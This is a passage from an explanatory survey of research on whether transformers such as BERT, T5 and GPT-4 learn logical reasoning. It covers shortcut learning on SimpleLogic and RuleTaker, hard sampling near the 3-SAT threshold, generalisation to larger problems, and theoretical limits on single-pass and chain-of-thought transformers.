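Schlegel and colleagues then sorted the unsatisfiable problems by the length of the prover's proof. They compared models trained on ordinary random problems with models whose unsatisfiable training problems all had proofs of at least 22 lines. In the table, "short" proofs have at most 12 lines and "long" proofs have at least 42. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

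| Sentences in the fragment | Ordinary training: short | Ordinary training: long | Long-proof training: short | Long-proof training: long | Long-proof training: satisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every non-artist is a beekeeper | 98 | 84 | 68 | 100 | 57 |
| Every artist chases some beekeeper | 99 | 74 | 61 | 94 | 89 |
| Every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter | 99 | 70 | 33 | 99 | 86 |
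| The same, also with "who is not a dentist" | 70 | 42 | 61 | 96 | 50 |
| Every non-artist chases some non-beekeeper | 98 | 70 | 72 | 73 | 52 |

The ordinary models did worse on long proofs, but that could just mean that long proofs are hard. The models trained on long proofs are better evidence, because in every fragment but the last they did much worse on short ones. A method that searched for contradictions should find the short ones more easily. Some of these models' high scores come from a bias towards answering "unsatisfiable", as scores of 50% to 57% on satisfiable problems show. The clearest case is the third fragment, where the model recognised 86% of satisfiable problems and 99% of long contradictions, but only 33% of short ones.

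Schlegel and colleagues also built problems around chains of a chosen length. They turned each unsatisfiable problem into a satisfiable one by reversing one link, so the two looked almost the same. In the first fragment, RoBERTa trained on chains of two to six links scored 96% on a test with chains of up to ten, but only 54% on ordinary random problems. The constructed problems had included every type of contradiction possible in that fragment. The model had learned something that worked for longer chains but failed when the surrounding sentences came from a different generator.

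### What failure on another set proves

Zhang and colleagues argue that BERT hasn't learned to reason, because it does well on only one of the two sets of SimpleLogic problems. The right answer to a problem doesn't depend on which program generated it, so a model that had learned to reason would do well on both sets.

SimpleLogic rules out several common explanations for such a failure. The wording is the same in both sets, no outside knowledge is needed, and Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with BERT's architecture could solve every problem in the space. They add that each training set covers the whole space, but only in the sense that every problem has some chance of being drawn. A set of 560,000 problems out of 10³⁶⁰ may contain hardly any that resemble a deep problem from the other generator.

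The results show that BERT didn't learn the correct procedure for the whole problem space, but it may still have learned more than statistical patterns. The RP-trained model got 99.3% of LP problems right at depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3, which the weak correlations in the data can hardly explain. It also scored 88.3% at depth 6 on the balanced problems, where counting rules is almost useless. These scores fit a model that follows short chains fairly well and relies on statistical cues when the chains get longer.

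The cause of the remaining errors is also uncertain. Even with the number of rules balanced, accuracy on LP problems of depth 6 was 68.1%, far below the LP-trained model's 99.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to other features, but they tested the effect of removing only one. BERT may also have learned an inference method that fails on the layered structure of LP problems.

Sources differ on how far the argument applies to other models. In his slides, Van den Broeck answers the question of whether bigger transformers would solve the problem with "No, already 99% accurate", presumably because training does little to replace a model's shortcuts with a better method once the model makes almost no errors. Schlegel and colleagues are more cautious. They say that a low score on such a test reveals a missing ability but a high score doesn't prove that the ability is there, and they allow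 that some other network might pass their tests. Goedecke, a blogger, objects to a later study that drew general conclusions about written reasoning from a toy model, partly because he thinks reasoning probably requires language. That objection applies less directly to BERT, which had learned from ordinary text before it saw SimpleLogic. But BERT had to answer without writing anything down, so its failure is weak evidence about models that can write out their reasoning.

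### Training on written proof steps

Training on proofs might teach a model to reason if training on correct answers alone doesn't. In an early attempt, *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (2020) trained transformers to write a proof before answering questions about short stories. The models had trouble with problems that needed longer proofs than those in training, and on the simplest stories, models that didn't write a proof tended to answer better.

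Enström and colleagues tried two forms of proof training on SimpleLogic with BART, a text-generating transformer of about BERT's size. The first model wrote out a whole proof ending in "true" or "false". Trained on RP, it scored 84.5% on RP and 75.2% on LP, both lower than BERT's scores in the same study. Trained on LP and tested on RP, it scored 80.6%, compared with 75.0% for BERT. But the LP-trained model had also picked up the pattern that deep problems tend to have "false" answers, and it gave that answer too often.

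Their second model worked one step at a time, like the step-by-step version of ProofWriter, except that BART only named the rule to use and an ordinary program checked and applied it. This repeated until BART output "true" or "false". The system scored above 99.8% on RP, LP and balanced RP, whichever set it had trained on, and more than 99% of its proofs had no faulty or missing steps. BART's most common error was naming a rule that wasn't in the problem, often by leaving out a condition or using a synonym, such as "courageous" for "fearless".

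Part of the system's success comes from the program, which keeps track of the facts and rejects rules that don't apply. BART still has to pick a usable rule and decide when to stop, and it did both reliably on problems from a generator that wasn't used in its training. The comparison with whole proofs is imperfect because those proofs worked backwards from the question, while the single steps worked forwards from the facts.

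Models trained to write out whole solutions can also generalize to new formulas, at least on another task. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024), transformers trained to write out the steps of solving satisfiability problems stayed nearly perfect on formulas from other generators, as long as the number of variables matched the training range of 6 to 10 or 11 to 15. One test set paired satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas that differed in a single token, so statistical features were of very little help in telling them apart. The researchers concluded that the models had very likely learned procedures that apply to all formulas with that number of variables. This is good evidence that the models did not simply rely on cues, but it doesn't show what happens with more variables.

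Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for good output, may not need worked solutions. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026), a transformer trained on chain problems of at most four steps also solved problems of up to eleven. In the paper's theory, success depends on having enough simple examples in training.

Vompa and Tammet asked whether practice in writing out steps helps a model answer without them. They trained small transformers on RP and tested them on LP, using symbols labelled as facts, conditions or conclusions instead of English sentences. Training some models both to answer directly and to write out forward chaining raised the accuracy of their direct answers on LP by an average of 18.9 points at depths up to 6. Adding the edited twins raised it by another 7.1 points in models that also practised written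 steps, but had no clear effect in the others. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that relies on cues has nothing left to learn from when the cues are removed.

Even with these measures, their eight-layer model scored 95% on RP and 62% on LP at depth 6, much like BERT. The gap between direct answers and written reasoning closed only when they added layers, up to 128, and only for depths within the training range. So size did help, contrary to Van den Broeck's short answer, but in combination with changes to the training. The experiment also suggests that statistical features were only part of the problem and that having too few layers contributed to the failure.

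General-purpose models offer another test because they weren't trained on problems from either generator for these experiments. Vompa and Tammet gave Qwen 3, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, RP and LP problems and one worked example. When it wrote out its steps, it scored above 90% on both sets at depths up to 6. When it had to answer immediately, its accuracy on LP was close to 50% from depth 2 onwards.

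*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) tested models on SimpleLogic-style problems with depths up to 11, and on a second version with random characters in place of the adjectives. GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored 100% on both. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with words and 65% with random characters. BERT, trained on 40,000 of the ordinary problems with depths up to 7, scored 71% and 61%. The paper varied the depth and vocabulary but didn't compare the two sampling methods, so GPT-5's perfect score doesn't show how it would do on the transfer test that BERT failed.

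## What happens when the rule sets are hard and keep growing?

Forward chaining solves every SimpleLogic problem without guessing, and RuleTaker problems rarely require a guess. Neither test measures how well a transformer handles rules that leave several possibilities open. Richardson and Sabharwal wanted rule sets that force even a conventional solver to guess and backtrack. These take some effort to find, because randomly generated rule sets are mostly easy.

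### Why most random rule sets are easy

The usual way to generate a random 3-SAT problem is to pick three different variables at random for each clause and negate each one with probability ½. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) used such problems to study what makes satisfiability hard. Their difficulty depends mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables, α.

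A three-literal clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments. With n variables and m random clauses, the average number of satisfying assignments is therefore 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. For 12 variables, this gives:

| Ratio α | Clauses | Average number of satisfying assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 166 |
| 4 | 48 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 72 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 96 | 0.01 |

At a ratio of 2, rule sets usually have so many solutions that a solver soon finds one. At a ratio of 8, about 99% of the rule sets are unsatisfiable, because the share of satisfiable sets can't exceed the average number of solutions per set. These sets are easy too, since with so many rules almost any guess quickly leads to a contradiction.

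The hard problems lie in between. Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, explain that these problems have few solutions but many partial ones, so a solver can get a long way before an early guess turns out to be wrong. In their experiments with 200 variables, the solver's effort peaked where the share of satisfiable problems dropped from almost 100% to almost zero. The hardest problems they found at low ratios were many times easier than the easiest unsatisfiable ones near the peak. The critical region is the range of α where a random rule set is about as likely to be satisfiable as not.

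The critical region also matters because, outside it, the number of rules predicts the answer. Crawford and Auton point out that one can predict whether a large random problem is satisfiable just by counting its clauses. A model tested on a wide range of ratios could score well without doing any logic, much as BERT could get many SimpleLogic problems right by counting rules. The cue works in the opposite direction here, because each extra rule makes "satisfiable" less likely.

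### Where the threshold lies

The switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable becomes more abrupt as the number of variables grows. For 3-SAT, a statistical physics calculation puts the switch at about 4.267 clauses per variable, according to *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (Panchenko, 2026). For two-literal clauses, mathematicians have known since 1992 that it occurs at one clause per variable.

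For a long time, nobody could prove that the 3-SAT switch settles at one fixed ratio as problems get larger. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, reports that Carenini proved this in 2026 for every clause length of three or more, and that OpenAI published another proof shortly afterwards. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) proves that the switch happens at a ratio of at most 4.268. Whether the physicists' method gives the exact threshold for 3-SAT is still open.

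Small problems reach an even split between satisfiable and unsatisfiable at a higher ratio than the limiting value. Crawford and Auton found that half of all random problems with 200 variables are satisfiable at 854 clauses, a ratio of 4.27. With 20 variables the halfway point is about 91 clauses, a ratio of 4.55, and with three variables it is about 19 clauses, a ratio of 6.3. The shift from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable is also more gradual in small problems. Someone who generated 10-variable rule sets at a ratio of 4.27 would get more satisfiable than unsatisfiable ones, and would have to add rules to reach an even split.

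The halfway point also depends on how the program draws its clauses. Crawford and Auton warn against applying their ratios to problems from other sources, so researchers who use other kinds of rules have to find the critical region again by experiment.

### From random clauses to English rules

Richardson and Sabharwal adapted the standard random method to produce English text. Their program works as follows:

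1. It takes a number of variables n and picks a number of clauses m, so that m ÷ n falls within a chosen range.
2. For each clause, it chooses a length of two or three literals. One setting controls how often it picks three, so the program can produce pure 2-SAT, pure 3-SAT or a mixture.
3. It picks that many different variables and negates each one with a set probability.
4. It picks an English template that fits the clause and fills it with nouns.

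The researchers adjusted the range of ratios for each number of variables so that most problems came from the region where 40% to 60% of rule sets are satisfiable. They call this hard sampling. A model that used only the ratio could answer at most about 60% of such problems correctly.

The program writes in two simple languages. The food rules, such as "If carrot and not steak then apples", are in the one Richardson and Sabharwal call the Grounded Rule Language (GRL). Its rules follow the template "If (no) X and (no) Y then (no) Z", with nouns from a list of about 50 foods. Problems in the main GRL set have 5 to 12 variables, capped at 12 partly because the models could read only a limited amount of text.

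The second language, the Grounded Relative Clause Fragment or RCL, is closer to ordinary English. It describes people and their occupations:

- Every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker.
- No baker who is a gardener is a philosopher.
- John is a doctor or a philosopher or not a baker.

These three sentences are satisfiable, for example if John is a doctor and a baker but neither a philosopher nor a gardener. The first two are rules that apply to everyone, and the third is a fact about one person. Another template, "Everyone who is not an X and not a Y is a Z", covers clauses with three positive literals, which a sentence beginning "Every doctor who" can't express.

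To turn an RCL problem into propositional logic, the researchers write out each general rule once for every person named. "John is a doctor" and "Mary is a doctor" then count as separate variables, called ground variables. Each RCL problem has 16 to 70 of them.

### How much work the problems take

Richardson and Sabharwal measured how hard these problems are by running the theorem prover Z3 on each dataset. They recorded its decisions, which are roughly its guesses, and its conflicts, which indicate how much it had to backtrack.

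| Dataset | Variables | Conflicts, average | Conflicts, median | Decisions, average | Decisions, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | – | 0.0 | 0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| GRL | 5–12 | 3.4 | 4 | 5.4 | 4 |
| RCL | 16–70 | 7.6 | 6 | 29.7 | 6 |
| Larger GRL problems | 20–50 | 22.0 | 13 | 29.3 | 13 |

The counts, especially the number of decisions, depend partly on how Z3 works internally, but they still differ clearly between RuleTaker and the GRL problems, where the solver typically has to backtrack about four times. The researchers stress that all of these problems, even the hard ones, are trivial compared with the ones that specialists use to test SAT solvers.

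RuleTaker's problems are easy because of how they were sampled. Its rules can take the form "If the lion is (not) red and the lion is (not) big then the lion is (not) rough", and such rules can express any three-literal clause. The language therefore allows NP-complete problems, but the RuleTaker generator rarely produces one that requires search.

### Models trained on RuleTaker meet harder problems

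Richardson and Sabharwal used the same language to build a harder version of RuleTaker. RuleTaker problems contain plain facts and rules with a single condition, which random 3-SAT doesn't produce, so the researchers let their program pick the same variable more than once in a clause. "Red or red or red" becomes the fact "The lion is red", and "not red or not red or rough" becomes "If the lion is red then it is rough". The new problems had five to seven variables, to keep them about as large as the original ones.

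They trained T5 and RoBERTa on the version of RuleTaker that has the answers yes, no and unknown, and tested them on both kinds of problem. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Always the most common answer | T5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RuleTaker | 43.0 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Hard RuleTaker | 50.0 | 57.7 | 59.6 |

Both models lost about 39 to 40 points. Richardson and Sabharwal take this as evidence that even a modest increase in difficulty can ruin a model's performance. But the new problems also came from a different generator, which may explain part of the drop. BERT's accuracy on SimpleLogic fell almost as far when only the generator changed. Testing the same models on easy problems from the new generator would help separate the two causes.

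When T5 was trained on hard GRL problems instead of RuleTaker, it scored 98.0% on new ones with five variables and 95.4% with seven, so the earlier result does not show that rule sets of this size are beyond a transformer. Models could do well on RuleTaker without learning much of what the harder problems require.

### Hard, naive and biased training sets

If the choice of training problems matters this much, hard sampling should produce better models. To test this, Richardson and Sabharwal trained three copies of T5 on GRL problems with 10 variables:

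- **Hard sampling** took problems from the critical region.
- **Naive sampling** took them at random from a wide range of ratios.
- **Biased sampling** took only easy problems, from the two ends of the range.

They then tested all three on easy and hard problems with 5 to 10 variables.

| Training problems | Easy test problems | Hard test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 88.4% | 77.1% |
| Naive | 89.7% | 78.7% |
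| Hard | 92.4% | 86.4% |

The model trained with hard sampling scored 7.7 points higher on the hard problems than the one trained with naive sampling. It also did best on the easy problems, which it had seen least, so the similarity between the training and test problems probably doesn't fully explain the gain. Naive sampling was barely better than training on easy problems alone, presumably because most problems across a wide range of ratios are easy.

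The likely reason is that hard sampling removes a shortcut. In the biased set, a model can get nearly every answer right by checking whether there are few rules or many, so it has little need to learn anything else. This shortcut hardly works near the critical region. But the model trained on biased data must have learned more than counting, because it still got 77.1% of the hard problems right, well above the roughly 60% possible from the ratio alone.

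### From 5 variables to 50

For the main experiment, Richardson and Sabharwal trained T5 and RoBERTa on about 150,000 hard GRL problems with 5 to 12 variables. They first trained both models on 60,000 simpler problems with two-literal clauses, which they found indispensable for stable training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new problems of the same sizes.

| Model | 5 variables | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | Average |
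|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 90.7 | 88.3 | 93.4 |
| RoBERTa | 96.4 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 83.4 | 89.5 |

These are strong results on problems that usually require backtracking. Even so, T5's error rate is almost six times as high at 12 variables as at 5, although it trained on both sizes. A larger network did not seem to help, since the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 did about as well in earlier trials as this 770-million-parameter one. An older type of network with no earlier training on text scored close to chance.

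The researchers then tested T5 on larger problems, with 20 to 50 variables, that it had never trained on. They also trained four copies of T5, each on a smaller dataset with problems of a single size. The next table shows percentage accuracy on hard problems. The scores come from the problems the researchers used to choose between training runs, so some differ slightly from those above.

| Trained on | 5 variables | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
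|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 variables | 95.9 | 83.8 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| 8 variables | 94.0 | 87.9 | 81.6 | 74.8 | 67.5 | 58.3 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| 10 variables | 89.7 | 86.3 | 82.5 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 60.1 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| 12 variables | 91.1 | 84.9 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 70.1 | 60.3 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| 5 to 12 variables | 98.1 | 93.6 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 80.7 | 72.7 | 61.4 | 51.8 |

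Models generalize to smaller problems much better than to larger ones. The model trained on problems with 12 variables scored 91.1% on problems with 5, while the model trained on 5 scored 67.4% on problems with 12. Training on larger problems improved scores on still larger ones, but the gains soon leveled off. The models trained on 10 and 12 variables scored almost the same on problems with 20 or more.

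The model trained on all sizes did best everywhere, including on each size that another copy had specialised in. Its training data had both a mixture of sizes and far more examples, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

The model's 80.7% accuracy at 20 variables is a success, because there are about a million possible assignments, compared with 4,096 for the largest training problems, and the ratio of rules to variables gives little help. Richardson and Sabharwal describe this as a degree of "scale-invariance", their term for generalisation to larger problems. But accuracy then falls steadily and is close to chance at 50 variables. The single-size models score exactly 50.0% there, the same score a model would get by giving the same answer to every problem.

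An ordinary SAT solver would take longer on the larger problems but would still get them right, so Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that T5 is far from having learned a general method. Their conclusion seems sound for this model, although we can't tell from the scores what it learned instead. It might have learned an approximate procedure that works on small problems, or features that predict the answer in small rule sets but not in larger ones.

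T5 was also tested on easy problems, which come from the extremes of the range of ratios and so require much less search. The model trained on all sizes scored as follows, in per cent.

| Test problems | 5 variables | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.6 | 96.0 | 92.6 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 84.9 | 69.8 | 59.1 |
| Hard | 98.1 | 93.6 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 80.7 | 72.7 | 61.4 | 51.8 |

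At 30 variables, the model scores 12 points higher on easy problems than on hard ones, so the amount of search seems to matter. At 50 variables, it gets only 59.1% of the easy problems right, not much better than guessing, and the amount of search can't explain that. By Crawford and Auton's counts, a hard problem has about 217 rules at 50 variables, compared with about 90 at 20. Written out, 217 rules exceed the 512-token inputs T5 was originally trained on, so length may be part of the reason.

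### Why RCL problems with 70 variables are easier than they look

The results for RCL seem to contradict this. Models trained on RCL problems kept most of their accuracy even at 60 to 70 ground variables, as the percentage scores below show.

| Model | 16–21 ground variables | 25–32 | 35–48 | 60–70 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 95.9 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 92.9 | 94.7 |
| RoBERTa | 96.0 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 94.0 | 95.2 |

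These models had trained on problems of the same sizes, so the scores don't show generalisation to larger ones. But T5 had also trained on GRL problems with 12 variables and got only 88.3% of those right.

The general rules in an RCL problem involve only 5 to 8 occupations. The large numbers of ground variables come from repeating these rules for each person. With seven occupations and ten people, there are 70 ground variables, and the single sentence "Every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker" stands for ten clauses, which keeps the text short. The ratio α stays the same because the repetition multiplies the rules and the variables by the same number.

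Richardson and Sabharwal suggest that the models learned to exploit a symmetry between the general rules and their copies. A simpler reason may also be that none of the sentence templates mentions two people at once, so John's occupations don't restrict Mary's. The whole set is satisfiable exactly when each person's occupations can be chosen without contradiction, and one can check each person separately. For ten people and seven occupations, this takes at most 10 × 2⁷ = 1,280 combinations, whereas a problem with 70 interlocking variables has 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹.

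An RCL problem with 70 ground variables is therefore more like a batch of small problems than one large one. T5's 92.9% is consistent with this, since T5 scored a similar 94.3% on GRL problems with 8 variables. The number of variables is a good measure of difficulty only when the rules connect the variables.

### Does the theoretical difficulty of the language matter?

GRL and RCL both allow NP-complete problems. Madusanka and colleagues compared languages of different theoretical difficulty, using hard sampling for each. Two of their five fragments of English are close to propositional logic:

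- **S** has sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper", "No artist is a beekeeper" and "Some non-artist is not a beekeeper". Its general rules have two literals each, so a program can follow chains of implications, as in 2-SAT.
- **W** adds sentences such as "Every artist who is not a musician is a writer". These rules have three literals, which makes the problem NP-complete.

A "some" sentence states that at least one person has certain properties. One can decide whether a set of sentences is satisfiable by checking, for each "some" sentence, whether a single person could have those properties and obey all the general rules.

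The researchers located the critical region of each fragment by generating random sets of sentences and measuring what share of the sets were satisfiable. They used only the ratios at which that share was between 35% and 65%. For each fragment, they trained T5 on 120,000 problems, half of them satisfiable, and tested it on 10,000 new ones. The problems in S and W had 6 to 16 nouns.

T5 scored 88.3% on S and 80.7% on W. DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, scored 89.0% and 78.6%. On three richer fragments, which add verbs such as "admires" and then pronouns, T5's accuracy fell further, from 79.5% to 70.1%.

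This order broadly matches the theoretical difficulty of the fragments. Schlegel and colleagues had found no such match on similar fragments, but they did not select problems from the critical region, so easy problems may have hidden the differences. Madusanka and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between S and W. A contradiction in S is a fairly simple chain, which a model can learn to recognise, while contradictions in W can be more intricate. The problems in W are also longer, averaging 129 words compared with 83.

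Another of their experiments makes theoretical difficulty look less important. When they trained T5 on all five fragments together, with the same 120,000 problems from each, its accuracy rose to 85.0% on W and fell to 86.7% on S, narrowing the gap from 7.6 points to 1.7. Accuracy on the most difficult fragment also rose, from 70.1% to 82.2%. With only 24,000 problems from each fragment, accuracy on all five fell to between 68% and 74%.

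Training on other fragments easily raised T5's score on W, which suggests that NP-completeness had not set a limit for the model. Madusanka and colleagues say the result raises doubts about how difficult their problems are. They suspect that many contradictions in the richer fragments arise from the simpler sentences those fragments contain. Sampling from the critical region makes hard problems more common, but it doesn't guarantee that every problem is hard.

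### Larger problems in S and W

Problem size had a clearer effect. Madusanka and colleagues took the models trained on problems with 6 to 16 nouns and tested them on problems with up to 24. The table shows T5's accuracy in per cent.

| Fragment | Same sizes as in training | Up to 20 nouns | 20 to 24 nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 88.3 | 75.0 | 71.3 |
| W | 80.7 | 75.3 | 71.2 |

S loses its whole advantage as soon as the problems are larger than those in training. This is strong evidence that T5 had not learned to follow chains of implications in general, because that method works equally well for any number of nouns. The limit on text length is an unlikely cause. At the same ratio of sentences to nouns, the largest problems in S would be somewhat under 200 words, a little over twice the training average, and the researchers allowed up to 1,024 tokens.

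The same lead researcher reached a similar result with sentences about numbers of people. In *Reasoning with Natural Language*, Batawala Acharige (2025) trained Flan-T5 models on such problems, which generalised very little to larger ones. Results were similar across three model sizes. Batawala Acharige concludes that transformers "are still unable to learn the rules of inference". This may be too sweeping for the trained models. T5 was still right more than 70% of the time on the larger problems in S and W, so part of what it had learned did carry over.

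### GPT-4 without training on the task

All the models so far had trained on many labelled examples before the test. Madusanka and colleagues also tested general-purpose models without such training, on smaller problems with 5 to 10 nouns for S and W. They used 200 problems of each size, half of them satisfiable.

Only GPT-4 did reasonably better than guessing, and it was well ahead of ChatGPT on every fragment. Its accuracy declined as the number of variables grew, even within this small range. The choice of fragment mattered much less than it had for the trained models. This may be because GPT-4 was not using a method that works especially well on the simple chains in S, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

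Madusanka and colleagues give two possible causes for the decline, because each added variable enlarges the search and lengthens the text. They also asked GPT-4 for a one-word answer, so it could not write down a trial assignment and revise it.

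## How many steps of inference can a transformer carry out?

BERT, RoBERTa and T5 did all their inference in a single pass through their layers, as GPT-4 did when it had to answer in one word. Their errors on longer chains and larger rule sets could mean that no parameters would let the network do better, or that better parameters exist but training didn't find them. Theorists address the first possibility by working out what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters.

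### A BERT built by hand

Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand so that the network carries out forward chaining. They proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that takes at most n − 2 rounds of forward chaining. BERT-base, which they also trained, has 12 layers, so it can solve problems that take up to ten rounds.

The first layer turns each rule in the text into a record with three slots for conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a code that identifies an adjective and a number for its truth value. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, the empty slots are filled with conditions that always count as true. A fact becomes a rule whose conditions are all filler.

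Each of the next layers performs one round of forward chaining in two stages:

1. Every condition slot looks for a conclusion slot with the same adjective and copies its truth value. It does this by attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions in the text. The copying is slightly inexact, so "true" arrives as a number between 0.8 and 1 and "false" as a number between 0 and 0.2.
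2. The layer adds up the three values of each rule. If the sum is s, the new truth value of the conclusion is 10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

Three true conditions add up to at least 2.4, which makes the result 1. If any condition is false, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. A rule therefore takes effect only when all its conditions hold.

In one SimpleLogic problem, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the question is whether she is dull. The rules include "If shiny, then tame", "If tame, then friendly" and "If friendly, then dull". The hand-built BERT handles them like this:

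| Layer | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Records the rules and marks "shiny", "tender" and "lonely" as true |
| 2 | Derives "tame" |
| 3 | Derives "friendly" |
| 4 | Derives "dull" |
| 5 to 11 | Apply the rules again, with "dull" staying true |
| 12 | Copies the value of "dull" to the position that gives BERT's answer |

Each layer applies all the rules at once. Layer 2, for example, also derives "hypocritical" and "homely" from "tender". The limit of ten therefore applies to the depth of reasoning, not the number of conclusions.

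Zhang and colleagues built a working network from this design, and it solved every problem up to depth ten using a small share of BERT's parameters. SimpleLogic stops at depth six, so BERT has more than enough capacity for it. Yet the trained BERT, with the same architecture, did little better than guessing on depth-six problems from an unfamiliar generator, and too few layers can't explain that failure. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

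### What a single pass cannot do

The hand-built BERT has too few layers for problems of depth 11. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a more general limit for transformers that answer in one pass, whatever their parameters. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, so a longer text adds work within each layer but doesn't increase the number of sequential steps.

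In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, a circuit of threshold gates does the same computation as the transformer. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and checks whether the count reaches a set number. Longer texts need circuits with more gates, but never more layers. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any network as parallel as a transformer would have similar limits, and parallel processing makes training on enormous amounts of text practical.

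The proof allows the numbers inside the network to become slightly more precise as the text gets longer, but real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers with fixed precision are confined to an even smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits can't reliably determine whether most of their inputs are 1.

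Some problems that ordinary programs can solve quickly probably lie outside TC⁰. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) reaches this conclusion by looking at memory. A program can compute a transformer's single pass with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, because it can recalculate intermediate values instead of storing them. L is the class of problems that a program can solve with that little memory. NL is the class it could solve if it could also make lucky guesses along the way.

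2-SAT is one of the hardest problems in NL, so a program that solved it in logarithmic memory would prove that L and NL are the same. Definite rules are harder still. To test whether a conclusion follows from them, we add its negation and check whether the resulting set of clauses is satisfiable. These are all Horn clauses, which have at most one positive literal each. Horn satisfiability is one of the hardest problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

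| Rule set | Fast ordinary method | One pass can solve every size only if |
|---|---|---|
| 2-SAT | Following chains of implications | L = NL |
| Definite rules | Forward chaining | L = P |
| 3-SAT | None known | TC⁰ = NP |

The last row follows from Merrill and Sabharwal's result. NP is the class of problems with quickly checkable solutions. The limits depend on all three equations being false, which theorists widely believe but have not proved. In October 2026, OpenAI proved that random choices add nothing to what a program can do with logarithmic memory, as the complexity theorist Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026). That result doesn't decide whether L equals NL or P.

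The table also shows that some problems are easy for an ordinary program but can't be solved in a single pass through a transformer. Forward chaining is fast, but each round may need the results of the previous round.

Both papers caution that their results apply only to sufficiently large problems, but neither says how large. A transformer might still solve every rule set of the sizes used in the tests. For example, a wide enough network could try all 4,096 assignments of 12 variables in parallel, although this becomes infeasible for 50 variables, which have about 10¹⁵ assignments. The theorems therefore don't explain why T5 made errors at 12 variables or predict the size at which a particular network must fail.

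### More layers for longer chains

The hand-built BERT needs one more layer for each extra step of inference. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that a network can use far fewer layers when every rule has a single condition. They study whether a set of arrows contains a path from one point to another. A rule such as "If tame, then friendly" is an arrow from "tame" to "friendly".

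The network first records every pair of points connected by a single arrow. In the next round, it finds all two-step connections by joining pairs where one ends at the point where the other starts. Joining those connections gives chains of up to four steps, then eight. Ten rounds of joining are enough for chains of 1,024 steps, while ten rounds of ordinary forward chaining reach only ten steps.

For n points, the construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A transformer with 32 layers could therefore handle up to 128 points, and one with 80 layers up to about 2.1 billion. But the network also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points, so the figure for 80 layers is purely theoretical.

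The same approach would work for 2-SAT, where a contradiction is a loop of implications. But a rule with several conditions, such as "If proud and quaint, then careless", can't be treated as an arrow from "proud" to "careless", because the conclusion also depends on "quaint". Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a number of layers growing with the logarithm of the input length can't be enough for Horn clauses unless NC = P, which would mean that many processors working in parallel could solve every problem in P in very few rounds. Theorists generally doubt this too.

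This difference may help explain some of the earlier training results. The Qwen3 model that learned to handle a lookahead of 256 without written steps worked with single-condition rules, for which doubling is possible in principle, though the model may not have used it. Vompa and Tammet used rules in the style of SimpleLogic, which can have several conditions, and their models needed up to 128 layers to match written reasoning.

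Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training can find solutions that use depth this efficiently. They gave transformers sequences of rearrangements of five objects, and the models had to output the combined rearrangement after each one. Each model trained on 100 million sequences. For each number of layers from 6 to 24, they measured how far into a sequence the model from the best training run stayed at least 95% accurate. That distance doubled with about every 4.8 additional layers. Making a six-layer network twice as wide extended it by only about seven rearrangements. On this task, the best runs came close to what is possible in theory.

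### What writing out the steps adds

A model that writes before it answers goes through all its layers again for each new token, and each pass can use what earlier passes wrote. The number of steps it can do in sequence then grows with the length of its text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for different amounts of writing:

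- **A logarithmic number of tokens** adds very little. 2-SAT and definite rules stay out of reach, under the same assumptions as before.
- **A number proportional to the input's length** lets the model imitate any machine that reads a text once and has a fixed amount of memory. A single pass probably can't do this.
- **A polynomial number of tokens** lets transformers solve exactly the problems in P, which include all questions about definite rules.

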